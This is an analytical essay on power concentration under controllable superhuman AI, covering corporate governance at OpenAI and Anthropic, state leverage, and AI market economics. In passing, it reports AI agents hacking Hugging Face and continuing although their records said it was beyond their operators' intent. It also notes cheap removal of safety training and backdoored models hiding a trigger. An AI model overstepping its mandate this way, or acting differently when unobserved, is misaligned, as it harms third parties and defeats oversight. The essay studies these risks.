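# Who captures the output of a controlled superhuman AI, and how power concentrates

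## What does successful control settle, and what does it leave open?

A superhuman AI system outperforms the best human experts at most intellectual work. Safety research has mostly examined whether people could control such a system. A smaller body of work assumes they can and examines who would then get the money, knowledge and technology it produces, and whether a few people could use that output to gain lasting power over everyone else. Economists and political scientists have studied parts of this question in monopolies, oil states and corrupted governments. The difference here is that one organisation might own a machine able to do most of the work that societies now depend on large numbers of people to do.

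The heads of two leading AI developers have raised the issue of concentrated power. *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposes first solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on what people really want, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company ...". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told an interviewer he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI companies, which he said had come about "almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

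As of December 2026, the strongest systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But reliable control over them is still an assumption. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites an investigation by the evaluation group METR into a case that year in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents described the attack in their records as outside what their operators intended, but they carried on. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Großmann doubts that anyone will find a general way to certify that a complex system will behave in every situation. The proofs behind this doubt concern worst cases, however, and do not rule out narrower systems that people can check.

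### Control by whom?

A controlled system stays within the limits its operators set and carries out their instructions, but this leaves open who the operators are. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It separates the "entity" that sets the goals (a person, a board, a government) from the "system" the entity uses to reach them. On this definition, control is always relative to an entity, so one group can be fully in control of a situation in which another group has lost control. The phrase "humanity controls the AI" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which humans set the goals.

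The economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Avital Balwit draw a similar distinction in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022). They call a system directly aligned when it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on anyone else, and socially aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everybody it affects. In one of their examples, Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the data to avoid racial bias, but the program picks up race anyway from names, addresses and schools. In another, Mark builds a recommendation program to keep people on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and leaves it running. Better control would fix Ted's program, because it doesn't do what he wanted. Mark's program already does what he wanted, so better control would only make it more effective at keeping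 people on the network, which is what causes the harm.

Ted needs better engineering, but Mark's case calls for laws, norms or other outside pressure, because the people harmed have no say over the program.

Developers might avoid the problem by aligning systems with society in the first place. Altman's first step comes close to proposing this, since he defines alignment by what "we collectively really want". A developer who achieved that would already have completed much of his second step. Großmann objects that human values give no single fixed target, because they differ between people, conflict, and change over time, partly under the influence of AI itself. Other philosophers reply that a fair process could choose the principles without people having to agree on values. Großmann grants that this is more plausible but points out that somebody must then define the fair process. Either way,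 people must choose the values or the process, and making an AI obey its operator does not settle that choice.

### The operator of an obedient system

The worry predates the technology. In December 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed a book by the mathematician Norbert Wiener in *Le Monde* and imagined a governing machine (*machine à gouverner*) that would collect data on production and public opinion and work out the state's best moves. Dubarle wrote that a state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every contest and could offer everyone else a choice between ruin and planned cooperation. Wiener discussed the review in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised in 1954). He thought the machine was far too crude to dominate anyone by itself, but feared that "a human being or a block of human beings" might use it to increase their control over the rest.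 His one reassurance was that such machines could not yet cope with the vast range of possibilities in human affairs, a limitation that a superhuman system would not have.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, put the point in its modern form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He sorted possible systems into types, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 15* summarizes. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of long-range aims. Bostrom argued that even an oracle working exactly as intended would be a source of immense power, though it looks like the safest type because it does nothing in the world except reply. An oracle could give its operator a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to prevail over everyone else combined, and nothing guarantees that the operator would have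 any right to that power or would use it for the common good.

An AI that only answers questions can still give its operator great power, because answers can stand in for actions. The operator can ask for the easiest way to bring something about and receive step-by-step instructions, or even the source code for an AI that will do the job. The developer can't avoid this by sealing the system off completely, because a system with no effect on the outside world would be useless, so any system worth building has to give someone its output.

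Bostrom also noted that making a system easier to control can leave more to its operator's discretion. An oracle is the easiest type to confine, but whoever asks the questions makes every decision about its use. A sovereign is much harder to confine, but its builders could in principle design it to give no person or group special influence and to resist later attempts to change that. Bostrom suggested two partial remedies for the oracle. Its builders could make it refuse when it predicts that an answer would have catastrophic consequences, and a protocol could set who may ask what and how the answers are shared. Someone would still need the authority to write and enforce both, and these remedies don't settle who that should be.

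An organisation with an oracle has a decisive advantage only if it is well ahead of its rivals. If five rival organisations each had an equally good oracle, each would be powerful compared with the rest of the world, but none would have a decisive lead over the other four. Bostrom's oracle example shows that someone could use a perfectly obedient AI to dominate others, but how likely this is depends on what the system produces and who else can get it.

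### What the system produces

Output is anything the system produces that others value. Kinds of output vary in how easily the owner can keep them secret, how easily others can copy them, and whether the owner has a way to sell them.

| Kind of output | Secrecy | Copying | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services (software, legal work, tutoring) | Customers see the answers; the system behind them can stay hidden | Rivals need a comparable system of their own | Easy, by the task or by subscription |
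| Discoveries (a drug, a material) | Possible until a product or a patent reveals the idea | Cheap once known, unless a patent forbids it | As a product or a licence |
| Strategic advice (how to win a market, a lawsuit, an election) | Easy; only the operator need ever see it | Of little use to anyone in a different position | Possible, but it is worth most when rivals lack it |
| Weapons-relevant designs | Both owner and state have reasons to insist on it | Requires materials and factories as well as the design | Law leaves few buyers, mainly governments |
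| Better AI | Easy while the model stays inside the company | The trained model is a file; a thief also needs computers to run it | As access, or not at all |

Services and discoveries mostly reach the public, because their owner earns little from them otherwise. But an owner can benefit from advice without sharing it. An executive who receives an excellent plan for outmanoeuvring a regulator has no reason to sell or even mention it, so outsiders may never learn that it existed, and it would not show up in market statistics.

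Better AI differs from the other entries in the table because it improves all of them. Altman's essay suggests that speeding up AI research may be the most significant use of advanced AI. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that companies already use some models without releasing them to the public. An owner can therefore use its newest system privately while selling an older one.

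A discovery's category can also change over time. Großmann imagines a pharmaceutical company using AI to optimise how a protein binds to its target, for a medicine. Later, a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction. The same harmless discovery is now relevant to weapons.

### From authority to entrenchment

Control, capture and power are distinct but easily confused. Control is a relation between an operator and a machine. Capture, in the economic sense, means that the owner keeps the value of the output. Power is a relation between people. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapting the sociologist Max Weber, defines it as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even against resistance. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, puts "power centralization and unfair distribution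 of benefits" under one heading. Power and capture often go together, but a company can grow very rich without governing anyone, and a ministry that makes no profit can dominate a country.

The commercial route from a controlled system to lasting rule by a few has five steps: authority over the system, capture of the value, accumulation of wealth, conversion of wealth into political power, and entrenchment. To test these steps with an invented example, suppose a company's system designs a battery that costs $30 per kilowatt-hour to make. Existing batteries cost $100 to make and sell for about that, and the world buys a billion kilowatt-hours a year. The design is then worth $70 billion a year to somebody.

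**Authority.** The first link holds if the company's chief executive chose the project and decides what to do with the result. It breaks if a customer rented the system under a contract that gives customers whatever the system designs for them, or if a government with power over the company orders publication. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, but note that these could be separate parties.

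**Capture.** Market power is a seller's ability to hold its price above cost without losing its customers to rivals. If the company has a strong patent and charges $95, it keeps $65 billion a year and buyers save $5 billion. If rivals find a way round the patent and competition pushes the price down to $35, the company would make only $5 billion even if it kept every sale, and buyers would save $65 billion. The invention and the total gain are the same in both cases. Economists use the word "rent" for income beyond what was needed to produce a good. A superhuman system might produce the design for very little, in which case nearly all of the $65 billion would be rent.

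**Wealth.** The company's revenue may not turn into wealth held by a few people. Some of it goes to taxes, wages, and suppliers of chips and electricity. The rest builds up as capital, meaning assets that yield income, such as factories, data centres, patents and company shares. If pension funds own most of the company, millions of people become slightly richer, but if three founders own it and put the profits into more factories and data centres, the wealth stays concentrated. One comment in the expert study predicts that wealth concentrated in this way would spread from the digital economy into other sectors, especially physical assets.

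**Political power.** In state capture, private interests go beyond ordinary lobbying and shape laws and public decisions to their own advantage. The battery company is lobbying when it argues for a subsidy at a public hearing, but it has captured the regulator if it secretly drafts a safety standard that only its own battery can pass, and officials who expect jobs with the company adopt it. Courts, newspapers, elections and rival companies can all help prevent such capture, and 80,000 Hours expects people who are powerful today to "fight tooth and nail" to stay so. World output exceeds $100 trillion a year, so the battery's $65 billion is less than a tenth of one per cent of it, and by 80,000 Hours' count no company now earns even one per cent. A battery fortune might capture a regulator or a small state, but it seems unlikely to capture a large one.

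The case for taking this link seriously depends on many such products arriving at once and on most jobs being automated. Governments today have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because citizens work and pay taxes. 80,000 Hours argues that this reason would weaken if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. Elections might continue, but governments would depend on a handful of firms for money.

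**Entrenchment.** A monopoly on a battery design usually ends when the patent expires after twenty years, though somebody may find a better chemistry sooner. An owner whose AI can keep designing better batteries can keep renewing the monopoly, so a lasting position would have to rest on control of the AI rather than on any one invention. Stead and Hobbs list other ways power could become hard to reverse. Leaders might no longer need the officials and officers who can now desert them, workers might lose the leverage that comes from being needed, and whole societies might become unable to function without the owner's systems. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a demanding test for permanence, under which people must have lost both meaningful influence over the future and any realistic means of regaining it. Handing decisions to machines does not meet that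 test while people can still replace the machines or revise the arrangement.

Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that evidence for one step of such a pathway does not automatically support the rest. Proof that AI companies earn large rents, for example, would provide little evidence about coups. But the five steps are not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities does not show that the whole pathway is improbable. 80,000 Hours, which calls some of the underlying mechanisms "decently likely", stresses that wealth makes political influence easier to obtain and that control of a government makes wealth easier to obtain.

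Some outputs can also bypass the middle of the chain. The battery has to earn money before anyone can use it to buy influence, but the person with authority over the system can put strategic advice and weapons-relevant designs directly to political use, without a sale. Even fierce competition among battery makers would not prevent this.

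## Who decides what a controlled system works on?

At a large AI developer, several layers have authority over the system: staff with direct access, executives, the board, a special trust or foundation in some companies, shareholders, the partners that supply computing power, and the government. The table roughly describes these layers for an American company, with approximate speeds.

| Who | Can order | Can block | Speed |
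|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with direct access | Use or alter the model, within their permissions | Little alone; a great deal if they threaten to leave together | Minutes |
| Executives | Projects, training runs, releases | Almost anything staff propose | Hours to days |
| Board | A change of chief executive or policy | Large deals; sometimes a release | Days |
| Trust or foundation | A change of directors | A few decisions directly | Weeks |
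| Shareholders | The election of some directors | Mergers and changes to the charter, if they have the votes | Months |
| Cloud and chip partners | Only what a contract gives them | Some financing and computing capacity | Dates in the contract |
| Government | What the law allows, including priority for its own orders | Exports and its own purchases | Days to act, months to defend it in court |

The groups with the most formal authority tend to hear about a project last. If an executive wanted a plan for outmanoeuvring a regulator, an engineer could get one from the system within the hour. The directors would learn of it only if somebody told them. Trustees would then have to replace directors to change anything, and ordinary shareholders would probably never know.

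### Staff and executives

Staff are often the first to see a problem, but they can seldom stop a project alone. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned management about inadequate monitoring of new models during tests. The warning came months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The employees were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

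Staff have had far more power when they acted together. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety, so staff were not overriding a safety veto. But the board had full legal authority and still lost, because the company could not run without its employees. A walkout would be less of a threat to a company whose AI could do its employees' work.

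Both OpenAI and Anthropic leave the ordinary release decision to the chief executive. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the safeguards are good enough. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer. But if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic's system adds little to the risks other companies' AI already poses, both the board and the company's trust must approve the risk report.

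Sharma argues that a right to pause means little if the company can't afford to use it, and suggests that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments due in the year after September 2026 at $70.7 billion. If those payments were spread evenly, Anthropic would owe about $17 billion during a 90-day pause. It could cover that for now with the roughly $117 billion it expects to keep from its share sale.

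These procedures mainly test whether a model is dangerous. They do much less to govern what executives ask a safe and obedient model to do inside the company, where using it doesn't require release approval.

### Anthropic's trust, founders and shareholders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) acknowledges that this form allows directors to consider the public but does not make them answerable to it. The company therefore set up a trust of five people with no financial stake in the company, who would in time choose most of its directors. The trustees must serve the company's public purpose and have no private beneficiaries. They are also entitled to advance notice of certain major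 board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

The company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its preliminary prospectus, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
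| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Before the listing, common stockholders elected two directors, outside investors with preferred shares elected one, and the Trust elected four (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The Trust still elects four, but the general vote now fills the other three seats, and the founders' single share decides that vote by itself. With the listing, outside investors lost the one seat they had controlled, and the founders gained a guaranteed voting majority, which they had never had before, according to The Information's *Anthropic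 Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a majority of the founders directs the special share, so while all seven remain, four people can settle any general vote. Together the founders own roughly a tenth of the company, and they would keep their voting majority even if they gave nearly all of that away. If they cannot agree, the share follows the public's votes. It disappears once the voting company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

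The founders can't use this vote to choose the whole board. The Trust has four seats, but according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Their main power is to pick and remove directors, but a board committee can reject their choice for one designated seat and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to *Anthropic上市在即*, from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026). In late October the Trust had also left one of its seats empty, so its appointees were three of the six sitting directors rather than a majority.

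The Trust's independence is hard to judge. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and trustees now choose their own successors for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the design was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust would have real control of the company only after enough founders had left.

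Outsiders can do little to defend the Trust if insiders ignore it. Sharma reports that shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keep it throughout the case. Amazon and Google each own more than 10% of the company, but their non-voting shares don't appear to count.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's non-profit parent has broader formal powers than Anthropic's trust. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns only 26% of the business but can appoint and remove every director, as OpenAI confirmed in a memorandum with California's attorney general. The memorandum also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. In the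 procedures that Sharma describes, nobody at Anthropic outside management has such a general veto.

The weakness is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they oversee. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made some exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the foundation in September 2026 and attends commercial board meetings without a vote.

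### Partners with contracts

AI developers depend on a few suppliers of chips and data centres, several of which also own shares in the developers. Anthropic's suppliers have almost no votes in the company, but Zinner describes contracts that govern when it can draw on financing, which chip deliveries unlock payments, and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A developer that delayed a release for safety could miss such a target, so it might lose funding for being cautious even if no one at Google asked it to hurry. Zinner cautions that these rights do not prove that a supplier has used them to press Anthropic.

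Microsoft's position at OpenAI is stronger because it has a licence to the technology. That licence originally excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had built such a system, so the board could have cut off Microsoft's access just as the technology became most valuable.

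The two companies removed this clause in stages. Under their October 2025 agreement, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft, which then held about 27% of the business, had rights to models and products until 2032 whether or not OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the terms they agreed in April 2026, the licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments continue until 2030 regardless of technical progress. OpenAI's directors can still decide what the company builds, but they can no longer keep the results from Microsoft by declaring AGI.

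The licence does make it harder for one chief executive to dominate everyone with access to the system, because two companies have access instead of one. It also means that a safety decision by OpenAI's board may not bind everyone who can use the model.

### What a government can compel

A government's mildest way to influence an AI company is to use its power as a customer. The United States defence department did this to Anthropic in early 2026, in a dispute over two limits the company had placed on military use of its Claude models: no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and when Anthropic refused, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, went well beyond cancelling a contract. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that he sanctioned the company under two supply-chain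 laws, which exist to keep risky suppliers out of government systems.

Anthropic sued. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a federal judge in California suspended the sanctions before her in March, and that on 27 August the court ruled that the department's supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation and closed the case. Anthropic had to challenge one of the two sanctions separately in a federal appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend it while the case continued.

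The August ruling limits how the government may punish a developer. It does not require the department to buy from Anthropic, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within a day of the talks breaking down. People also disagree about whether Anthropic's limits on the department were proper. A company that tells an elected government which lawful things it may do is exercising a power nobody voted to give it. But surveillance law dates from a time when no agency had enough staff to watch everybody, and for a while the company's refusal imposed a limit that Congress had not put into law.

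During the dispute, officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them first. It is much less clear that he could use it to make a developer retrain a model without its restrictions, since that would mean ordering a product the company does not sell. President Biden also relied on the act in a 2023 executive order that made developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that executive order in January 2025.

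Secrecy rules affect who learns what the system has produced. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publishing it would harm national security. The government can also classify work done under its own contracts. These rules could keep a weapons design from spreading, but they could also prevent courts, legislators and rival companies from finding out what an obedient system is doing for the people who control it.

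Export controls let the government decide which foreigners may buy chips or obtain technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended them to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Such controls can stop a developer from sharing its output abroad, but they don't let the government decide what the developer does with it at home.

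Taking over a developer outright would give the government the most control, but would probably be the slowest option. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to avert a strike during the Korean War, and eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he had needed authority from Congress. Congress could authorize the takeover of an AI developer, but the Constitution requires fair compensation. According to Lichtenberg, 846.8 million shares are about 5% of Anthropic, so buying the whole company at the 20 November closing price of $88.91 a share would cost around $1.5 trillion.

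### The White House commitment and the case for public ownership

The government has so far preferred to let developers supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026, AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. The guests included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to Görgen, the document encourages companies to adopt internal controls during training and appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions. It also encourages them to hire an outside auditor who would report to an independent committee, which Zuckerberg said is each company's own board.

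No public authority receives the reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not say what they would be. Görgen objects that the arrangement gives authority to the same companies that failed to contain their systems. It still has some use, because an auditor creates a written record that directors, and later perhaps a court, could hold against management. But the commitment does very little when a system already obeys. The measures Görgen lists are meant to stop AI agents from breaking into places where their operators did not send them, so an executive who deliberately sends them somewhere would not breach any of them.

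Some critics want public ownership instead. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that the "handful of tech oligarchs" in charge are untrustworthy and that the public cannot see inside their laboratories. A more general democratic argument is that voters can remove a government, but no outsider can remove four founders who control a majority of their company's votes. A public owner would also be under less pressure to release a model early to meet a revenue target.

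The defence dispute is one of the better arguments against public ownership. Anthropic could resist the department because it was a separate organisation with its own lawyers and a reason to sue. If the government had owned the company, Hegseth or another official could have ordered the limits removed, and probably nobody would have gone to court. Public ownership would put the system under the people who already command the army and the police. Linch, a commenter replying to *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026), thought partial or full nationalisation was more likely than a company overpowering the state, and worried that the executive branch would then control the values developers train into their models.

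The heads of the companies disagree about how far the state should go short of ownership. According to *Sam Altman voices fears* (Wheatley, 2026), Amodei wants more government regulation, while Altman fears that people frightened of AI will trade away "a lot of liberty for safety" and leave control with a few. Both men have a stake in the question because any such rules would bind their companies.

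The government could also take a partial stake in an AI developer. In *Fourteen to One*, Herbst (2026) counts around forty companies in which the federal government already holds equity, including the chipmaker Intel, and finds no visible way for the returns to reach the public. A minority stake would give a government money and perhaps information, but without special voting rights it would give officials no more control over a developer like Anthropic than other shareholders have.

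### Limits built into the system

A developer could also train the system to refuse certain orders, whoever gives them. Anthropic attempts this with the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which it uses in training to describe how the model should behave. One danger it addresses is that leaders with AI would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can now refuse. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse too, even when Anthropic makes the request.

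Anthropic has a short list of things Claude must never do, which includes helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. In less extreme cases, it asks Claude to judge whether the power is legitimate. Claude should consider whether the person gained power by a process most people accept as fair, such as winning an election or building a better product, or by fraud, coercion or evading legal limits. It should also consider whether courts, voters or a free press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. A model that followed these rules would help a company win customers but refuse to help it rig an election.

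Anthropic wrote the constitution and can rewrite it, and the constitution deliberately leaves that possibility open. If Claude has strong evidence of serious misconduct by those in charge, Anthropic wants it to stop helping, but not to deceive anyone, sabotage their work or resist retraining, because a model with mistaken values might resist correction as firmly as one with good values. The rule can therefore stop an executive who types an improper request, but the executive could get around it by ordering a new training run. The constitution also covers only the models Anthropic offers for general use, and the company says it trains some specialised models that do not fully fit it.

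Removing a trained refusal can be cheap. In 2023 researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model, whose weights anyone could download, with less than $200 of computing. Inside a company, doing this unnoticed should be harder, because retraining requires access to the weights and normally involves several employees and a record of who approved it. A trained refusal therefore gives other people a chance to find out and object, provided the company really does require several people to approve changes. This protection would weaken as AI took over more of the training work.

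Cotra proposes that governments require developers to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. A chief executive who can revise a corporate document can't repeal a statute. Cotra recognises that this does not solve the retraining problem, and so also calls for internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train the model to do something different, and for a third party to verify compliance. The verifier would need to inspect the training process as well as the finished model, because a model with a hidden loyalty could behave lawfully in every test and change only when it received a particular signal.

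A system that obeys the law could still help its controllers secretly plan how to beat a rival or defeat a bill, since this is usually legal. A government that already dominated the legislature could also change the law, and the system would then obey the new one. In the defence dispute, Hegseth's department was asking for any *lawful* use, so a model trained only to obey the law would have had no grounds to refuse surveillance that the law allowed.

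## Will one developer dominate the market?

If a single developer had the only superhuman system, its executives and founders would decide who could use it and at what price. If five developers had similar systems, customers could switch between them, so none could charge much more than its rivals. Economists and lawyers disagree about which outcome the AI industry is heading toward, largely because they disagree about whether AI is a natural monopoly.

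### What makes a monopoly natural

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more firms could. To state this exactly, economists write C(Q) for the lowest cost at which one firm can produce a quantity Q. Costs are subadditive if

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

for every way of splitting the market's output between two firms. If even one split costs no more than leaving everything to one firm, the condition fails.

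High fixed costs, which a firm pays however much it sells, often produce a natural monopoly, but they are not enough on their own. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a ping-pong ball factory that costs $10 million, can make up to 100 million balls, and uses 5 cents of plastic per ball.

| Balls wanted | Cost with one firm | Cost with two firms, half each |
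|---|---|---|
| 80 million | $14 million (one factory) | $24 million (two factories) |
| 200 million | $30 million (two factories) | $30 million (two factories) |

The factory costs the same in both rows. In the second, demand is large enough to fill two factories, so a single firm has no advantage.

AI fits this example imperfectly. A full factory can't make more balls, but a developer whose data centres are full can copy its model to a new data centre without training it again. One developer could therefore serve a market of any size more cheaply than two, unless its running costs per user rose as it grew. But the saving can become too small to matter. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a model like GPT-5 might cost $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run for its users, and might bring in more than $10 billion. If two developers split those customers, the total cost would rise from $6 billion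 to $7 billion. At unchanged prices, more than $5 billion would be left after running costs, enough for five developers to train a model each, so the market would have room for several firms.

However, the $1 billion covers only one training run. A developer must also keep paying for research on the next model, or it will soon be out of date. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading developers lose money, and attribute the losses mainly to spending on research and growth.

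### The case for concentration

In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) concluded that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, with intense competition among the less capable ones. GPT-4 had cost over $100 million to train, and OpenAI could sell the same model to almost any industry at little extra cost. A newcomer would need chips, data and experienced engineers, and the leading companies had already secured many of these. They had also stopped publishing details of how their best models worked.

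OpenAI's lead did not last. The revised version of *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. This is close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of serving one more customer.

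Korinek and Vipra still thought a single developer could come to dominate the market. A developer that charges only its running costs never recovers what it spent on training, so some developers will eventually give up. Low prices today don't rule out a monopoly later. Digital platforms went through years of new entrants and heavy losses before a few survivors began to collect monopoly profits. Spending on computing for the most advanced models had also been roughly tripling each year, which reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. But the market was growing too. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for all generative AI in 2023, and by Goldstein and Salib's figures OpenAI alone expected more than $13 billion in 2025.

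*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the AI supply chain into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The American company Nvidia designs 80 to 95 per cent of the graphics chips used for AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the smallest chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, and their customers find it expensive to leave. Some businesses say that even a 20 per cent discount would not persuade them to switch.

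Narechania and Sitaraman fear that companies will use their strength in one layer of the AI industry to win another. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computing power, trains models and sells applications. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* describes how a dominant cloud company with a stake in one AI developer could refuse to sell computing power to that developer's rivals. Slawson thinks American courts would rule against a company that cut off established customers while it had computing power to spare. But the rivals would probably lose if the company could plausibly say that it wanted the chips to improve its own model, even slightly.

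Narechania and Sitaraman also describe a feedback loop in which the developer of a popular model collects more user data, uses it to improve the model, and so attracts more users. They doubt that free, downloadable models would solve these problems, because anyone who downloads one still needs chips or a cloud provider to run it at scale.

### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, confine their argument to general-purpose models and leave aside chips and cloud computing. They point out that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, even though Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017. Google had just invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had plenty of money and enormous data centres.

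Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that fast followers will keep matching the most capable models some months later at much lower cost. One reason is that training keeps getting cheaper. They cite an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $50 million in eight months and $12.5 million in two years. About 21 months after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. Starting from $100 million, the eight-month trend alone would have predicted about $16 million. Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 leaves out research too, and that others can now reuse DeepSeek's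 published methods.

The other reason is that performance rises slowly with computing power, in a relationship researchers describe as a power law. If performance were proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.1, doubling it would take 1,024 times as much computing, but a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing would still reach 79 per cent of its performance. A slightly worse model therefore costs far less than the best one. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no free model can do yet. They compare this to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halves every eight months, so a company that built first would soon face competitors who had paid far less.

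Goldstein and Salib also think user data matters much less than it used to. Until late 2024, developers improved models mainly by training them on more human writing. The most important method now is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Progress depends on engineers who can design good problems and virtual environments, and ordinary users' conversations contribute little. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found when a version of GPT-4o became too flattering.

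Korinek and Vipra allow that data from users could become valuable again in one case, since a model learning an electrician's job might have to watch real electricians at work. The same may be true of office work, where AI agents now carry out long tasks inside companies. A developer with many business customers could learn from which attempts succeeded, if its contracts allowed this, and a newcomer would have no such records. But Korinek and Vipra agree that user data is not the main source of improvement, so this part of the argument that one developer will dominate looks weak for now.

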